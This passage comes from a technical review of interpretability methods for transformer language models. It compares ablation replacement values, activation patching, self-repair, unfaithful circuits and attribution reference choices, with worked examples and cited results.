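
Some of these disagreements come from differences in what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works. One such model calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The connection from its input to its attention head matters only because it carries each token's position, which is the same for every input.

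Resampling leaves this position information intact while zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit with zero ablation but searched for it with resampling, and their three search algorithms appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and ablated connections throughout, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

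Caples and Neuhaus, who build circuits from SAE features, prefer mean ablation over a task because their circuits then need to include only what varies between the task's prompts. On a coding task, the circuits can leave out features that indicate "this is Python", since these are active in every example. With zero ablation, the circuits would have to include these features too, because, as a commenter on their post argued, they would need everything the model uses to produce the behaviour from nothing.

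A third option is to replace activations with their mean over general text. The table shows which kinds of component a circuit would need to include under each method, assuming the model uses them all and Python is rare in general text.

| What the component does | Zero | Mean over general text | Mean over Python prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same constant on all text | Included | Left out | Left out |
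| Signals that the text is Python | Included | Included | Left out |
| Tracks names that differ between prompts | Included | Included | Included |

Miller and colleagues agreed with a commenter that a mean over web text should work as well as zero for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name. The mean is arguably better for attention neurons because their zero point is partly arbitrary.

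Mean ablation hides components that supply a constant. For example, a circuit search based on mean ablation could leave out the neurons that produce LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, even though the model fails when those activations are set to zero. The resulting circuit would be sufficient only if the omitted neurons were held at their mean activations.

Researchers can check how much the choice of replacement value matters by repeating an experiment with more than one. Li and Subramani, for example, repeat their main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in two directions, without assuming that a single correct circuit exists.

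The result can also depend on whether researchers keep the circuit or remove it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* compared its selected heads with a set called "Near-zero" in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. When researchers kept only one set and zeroed all other heads, the Near-zero set scored best on several languages. But zeroing the Near-zero heads did much less damage than zeroing the selected heads.

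### Readable but unfaithful circuits

A circuit can score well and be easy to understand without matching how the model works. A recent dispute about this concerns weight-sparse transformers, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models with most weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed as many components as possible while preserving performance on a simple task, replacing each one with its mean over the training text. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts.

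In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated this work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones, as Gao and colleagues had found. But Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss.

Some of these circuits clearly did not match the model. In one test, Drori took a task in which the model predicts "he" or "she" to match a name, and changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model never learned this nonsensical rule, yet Drori's search found a circuit of about 30 components that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the normal task needed about 10 components. In another circuit, a head attended equally to all tokens, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name.

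Drori also tested whether circuits behave like the model on new prompts. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on the opposite-gender rule. Many of the 77 circuits that did well on the original sentences almost always failed on the same-gender ones.

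These results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are unfaithful, because the replacement values, models and tasks were different. Drori later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 components for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. One commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits and said they had generally found the opposite.

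Normalisation may have made it easier to find small circuits with zero ablation. Removing components reduced the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation turned a weak signal for the right answer into a strong one. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's scale, the circuits became much larger. But they were not reliably more faithful, because they handled the same-gender sentences better in one model and worse in another.

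A different reply to Drori argues that the problem affects both zero and mean ablation. A search that can remove many components can produce almost any behaviour by choosing ones whose effects cancel in the right way. The commenter suggests removing varying subsets of the excluded components, using an algorithm to choose the subsets that do the most damage. If the circuit is sufficient, it should work whichever of the other components are present. The algorithm needs limits, such as having to choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

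Drori also ranked components by how much ablating each one raised the loss, and found that the circuits left out many of the top 20. The omitted components often had activations that were hard to interpret and rarely near zero. Drori suspects that they act like a constant bias that keeps the model in its usual state. That could explain the result for zero ablation, but Drori saw the same pattern with mean ablation, which would preserve a constant bias, so some of these components probably do more than add a constant.

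### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen replacement can give a misleading result if later layers compensate for the ablation, which is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this by resampling attention heads one at a time in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that score. If ablating a head reduces its direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

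Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Part of the cause is the same amplification by normalisation, since removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream. If S and S′ are the factors by which the final normalisation divides the stream before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, the correct token's score changes by

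(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. If S/S′ is 1.05, the score rises by about 0.23, so the head appears to be harmful even though it helps.

The replacement value affects how often normalisation offsets part of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia 160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Across models, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

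Later neurons can also compensate for an ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Setting the head to zero also stops the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for one ablated head offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component matters. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect, though borderline components are easier to misjudge.

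Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, are especially hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because removing a backup changes little while the main head works, whatever the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well different methods identify backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Its score is the chance that a method ranks a random backup head above a random other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with the mean. A method that ablates heads together to account for their interactions scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four replacements.

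## Does patching in activations from another input avoid the problem?

Activation patching avoids the problem of a non-zero resting value if the neuron has the same resting value in both runs, because the constant then cancels. It can still produce an unrealistic internal state. The neuron does take the inserted value on another prompt, but that value may never occur in normal use alongside the current prompt's other activations.

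### Patching step by step

The earlier example needs two prompts that differ in one name: the correct next word is "Frodo" when Bilbo gives the sword and "Bilbo" when Frodo gives it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the first prompt (the clean prompt) and save its activations.
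2. Run it on the contrasting prompt (the corrupted prompt) and record its output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

One way to score the result is the logit difference, here the model's score for "Frodo" minus its score for "Bilbo". If this is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, patching the component restores half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The component can be as large as the whole residual stream at one position or, as Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* points out, as small as one neuron at one position.

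### Why the constant cancels

Suppose a researcher copies a neuron's activation from prompt x′ into a run on prompt x. By the formula a(x) = a₀ + Σᵢ kᵢfᵢ(x), the activation changes by

a(x′) − a(x) = Σᵢ kᵢ (fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x))

The resting value a₀ appears in both activations, so it cancels in their difference, as do features that are equally strong in both prompts. Only the features that differ remain, each multiplied by the neuron's sensitivity to it.

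For example, two neurons might both respond to "Bilbo is the giver" with k = 2, but one rests at 0 and the other at 3. The table shows how much each intervention changes their activations in the run where Bilbo gives the sword.

| Replacement value | Neuron resting at 0 | Neuron resting at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −5 |
| Mean of the two prompts | −1 | −1 |
| Value from the other prompt | −2 | −2 |

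Patching has the same effect on the two neurons, which carry the same information, whereas zero ablation affects them differently. Patching doesn't require the researcher to know or estimate the resting activation a₀. Mean ablation also cancels this offset, but it may set the neuron to a value it never normally takes.

### When the constant doesn't cancel

The resting value can depend on the token's position, as it probably does in models with massive activations. Suppose a neuron rests at 40 on the first token and at 0.5 everywhere else. One prompt begins with "Bilbo gave" and the other with "Yesterday Bilbo gave". A researcher who matches activations by word would copy the value 40 from "Bilbo" in the first prompt to "Bilbo" in the second. The resulting change of 39.5 would have nothing to do with who gives the sword.

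Attention neurons can have a similar problem even at the same position. In the earlier attention-sink example, a neuron's activation was 0.285 when its head was dormant and 1.66 when the head was active. Patching between those states changes the activation by 1.375, which is less than the 1.6 contributed by the relevant tokens. The offset doesn't fully cancel because the sink's contribution falls by 0.225 as attention moves away from it.

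Patching is also difficult when prompts don't line up token by token. If "Bilbo" is one token and its replacement is three, every later word moves by two positions, and copying activations position by position inserts values from the wrong words. Zhang and Nanda therefore replace names only with others of the same length in tokens. Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs can be hard or impossible to construct for some tasks, especially for more general abilities.

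A feature that both prompts contain will look unimportant, as with mean ablation on all-French text. Patching the French neuron between two French prompts changes nothing, even if the model needs it to produce French. That result is correct if the question is only how the model tells the two names apart, since the neuron plays no part in that. Zhang and Nanda similarly argue that a head that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't belong in a circuit for choosing between two of them. But to find out what the model needs to complete the sentence at all, a researcher would have to use a different contrast or an ablation.

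### Real values in impossible combinations

Chan and colleagues (2022) made a well-known argument for resampling as part of causal scrubbing, their method for testing hypotheses about how a model works. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise the argument as being that zero and mean activations both take the model too far from activations it could really have. They themselves prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it. Chan and colleagues' argument works well for the earlier neuron that is always near −1 or 1, because any resampled value is one the neuron really takes, while the mean isn't.

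But even when each activation is realistic, the combination may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching individual coordinates usually makes such combinations possible. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre.

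Patching can produce an unnatural state unless the set of natural states contains every combination of the values its neurons take individually. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural state and patching in one neuron's value at a time, each from a natural state where that neuron has the right value. If patching natural states always produced another natural state, the finished combination would be natural too.

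This condition fails whenever one neuron's value restricts another's, which must be common in a trained network. But the proof doesn't show how often a patch produces an unnatural state or how unnatural that state is. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of patches between random pairs end up outside it. The share could be much higher for neurons whose values nearly determine one another.

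Leaving the natural states is not always harmful. The later layers may ignore the change, for example because their weights give it no effect or because they respond only to an activation's sign. Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless to many claims about the model. They also construct a case in which patching is misleading. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the sign of y determines the model's decision. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so these two neurons cancel and have no effect on the decision. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), so y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), so y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), so y = −1 and the decision flips. The experiment makes h₂ look like the cause of the decision, although normally only h₃ and h₄ matter. Replacing h₂ with its mean would upset the balance as well. Grant and colleagues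 think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models, so the case shows what can go wrong without showing that it does.

They also measured unnatural states in language models. They compared natural residual-stream vectors with those produced by three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with 100 contexts and four token positions.
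- Reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They tested 2,000 vectors from layer 25 of the same model.
- Distributed alignment search learns a new set of axes on which some coordinates represent a chosen variable, then patches only those coordinates. They tested 1,000 vectors in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

They measured the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. With all three methods, the altered vectors were further from the natural ones than a second set of natural vectors was. None of these methods patches individual neurons, and the distances do not show whether the model's later computation was abnormal. But these methods often change a model's answers as intended, so an intended change in behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model's internal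 states are natural.

An experiment on small artificial networks suggests that the distance matters. Across 30 training runs of distributed alignment search, larger distances went with lower accuracy on classes outside the training set, and distance explained 73% of the variation. Training the method only to avoid unnatural states, instead of only to produce the right behaviour, cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a small penalty for unnatural states to the usual training objective also reduced the distance while preserving accuracy. But a smaller distance doesn't rule out harm, because even a small change can activate a part of the network that is normally inactive.

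Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related illusion that can arise when researchers patch a direction spread over many neurons. The direction can include a component along which activations never vary on natural inputs, but which changes the output when patched. The patch then works through a normally inactive route, even though the researchers seem to have found where the model stores a variable.

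### Choosing the contrasting prompt

The way a researcher corrupts the prompt affects how realistic the states are and which components seem to matter. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods. One replaces a key token with a similar one, as in the swap of Bilbo for Frodo. The other adds random noise to the token's vector, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors.

Zhang and Nanda tested both token replacement and added noise on the name task in GPT-2 Small. In clean runs, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, while noise left 26% of the attention on one name and 21% on the other. This split alone could reflect the loss of information about who gave the object, which the corruption is meant to remove. Better evidence comes from restoring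 an earlier group of heads, which normally direct the copying heads. This recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda consider this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information.

The two methods also located fact recall in GPT-2 XL differently, and the peak effect in its MLP layers was two to five times as large with noise. Noise complicates the cancellation argument. The resting value may still cancel, but the difference in features now includes the neuron's response to noise that neither prompt naturally contains.

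Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever possible because both prompts then produce natural activations. However, the patched run still mixes activations from the two prompts, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context. It recommends control experiments that patch in unrelated activations, which would show whether an arbitrary disturbance has the same effect.

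The choice of token to replace can matter just as much. Changing the giver's name in the second half of the sentence alters which name is correct, and when Zhang and Nanda did this, patching missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. When they instead changed the names in the first half, which are the ones those heads have to copy, almost every version of the method found all three.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. The resting offset cancels in both directions, but the results can differ.

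Their example is a small circuit in which a head and then a neuron process the words "Nobel Peace". Noising shows that the words' embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the clean output of everything before it. A researcher who used only denoising could therefore conclude that only the neuron matters.

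Heimersheim and Nanda advise using patching instead of ablation in most situations and trying a range of corrupted prompts. This is good advice for finding out how a model distinguishes two inputs, but it is less useful for a neuron whose main contribution is constant, because that contribution is the same on any two ordinary prompts and cancels. Li and Janson also object that a value from a matched prompt can still carry information about the original one, although patching ranked components much as their optimised constants did.

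### Reference values in attribution

Patching every neuron separately can take millions or billions of runs, according to *AtP* (2024), so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients instead. If m is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, attribution patching estimates the effect of changing a neuron's activation from a to a′ as

(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. One calculation gives the gradients for all neurons. The formula uses only the difference between activations, so any resting value they share cancels, as it does in patching.

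The estimate assumes the gradient stays constant between a and a′. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1) and the French neuron is at its resting value of 0.5. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect of raising the neuron to 2.5 is zero, but the true effect is 1.5. *AtP* identifies two classes of such false negatives, in which the estimate misses components that matter.

Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over the path from a reference value r to the actual activation a:

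(a − r) × ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂a evaluated at r + t(a − r)) dt

When only this neuron's activation changes along the path, integrated gradients gives exactly m(a) − m(r), the change in m from replacing the activation with r. Choosing a reference for attribution is therefore the same as choosing a replacement value for ablation. A reference of zero gives the effect of zero ablation, and a reference taken from a contrasting prompt gives the effect of patching.

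For example, suppose m equals the French neuron's activation. With a reference of zero, the neuron's score is 2.5 on French text and 0.5 on other text. With its resting value as the reference, the scores are 2 and 0. The zero reference includes the neuron's constant contribution in its score on every text.

DeepLIFT, an attribution method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, is an early example of measuring a neuron by its difference from a baseline. It first runs the network on a reference input, such as a blank image, and records every neuron's "reference activation". It then explains a prediction by how much each neuron's activation differs from that value. A reference activation equals the resting activation only if the reference input contains none of the neuron's features. Choosing such an input for a language model is harder than choosing a blank image.

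### Finding small circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests two references in a search for the MLP neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Each pair of sentences has one plural subject and one singular, such as "The parents" and "The parent", so the next word changes from "are" to "is". The search uses 300 pairs for each of four sentence types. It scores every neuron, keeps the highest-scoring ones, sets all the others to their means and tests the result on 40 new pairs.

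In the main version, the reference is the neuron's value on the other sentence in the pair. About 200 neurons then give almost perfect faithfulness, where the same neuron at two token positions counts as two. A method called RelP scores best. It treats the normalisation factors, the attention weights and part of SiLU as constants when calculating gradients. RelP needs one backward pass per input, compared with ten for the paper's version of integrated gradients.

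In the second version, the search uses only one sentence of each pair, with zero as the reference. This is more practical for ordinary text, where there may be no natural contrasting prompt. MLP neurons still give much smaller circuits than the MLP layer's outputs, and RelP still does better than integrated gradients. Both results also hold when the test sets the excluded neurons to zero instead of their means. These comparisons concern the size and accuracy of circuits, so the two references could still select different neurons.

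The reference has a larger effect in the paper's results on *MIB*, the interpretability benchmark. These tests cover attention heads and whole MLP layers in Llama 3.1. The table compares two references for attribution patching. The score is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Reference | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
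|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Contrasting prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Values from a contrasting prompt do better on all five tasks. But the test favours them because it also replaces the excluded components' activations with values from contrasting prompts. A search that uses the same replacement as the test should do well on it.

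The paper's later experiments show what can happen with a zero reference. In one, the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, and the search keeps neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next words. Twelve neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers removed them by hand because they were always active and seemed to provide no task-specific information.

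We would expect this of neurons with a large resting value, since a zero reference gives them credit on every input. Using each neuron's mean as the reference would have removed most of that credit automatically. But all the datasets used a similar prompt template ending in "Answer:", so some of the twelve neurons may respond to the template. Recording them on ordinary text would show whether they are exceptions to a resting value of zero.
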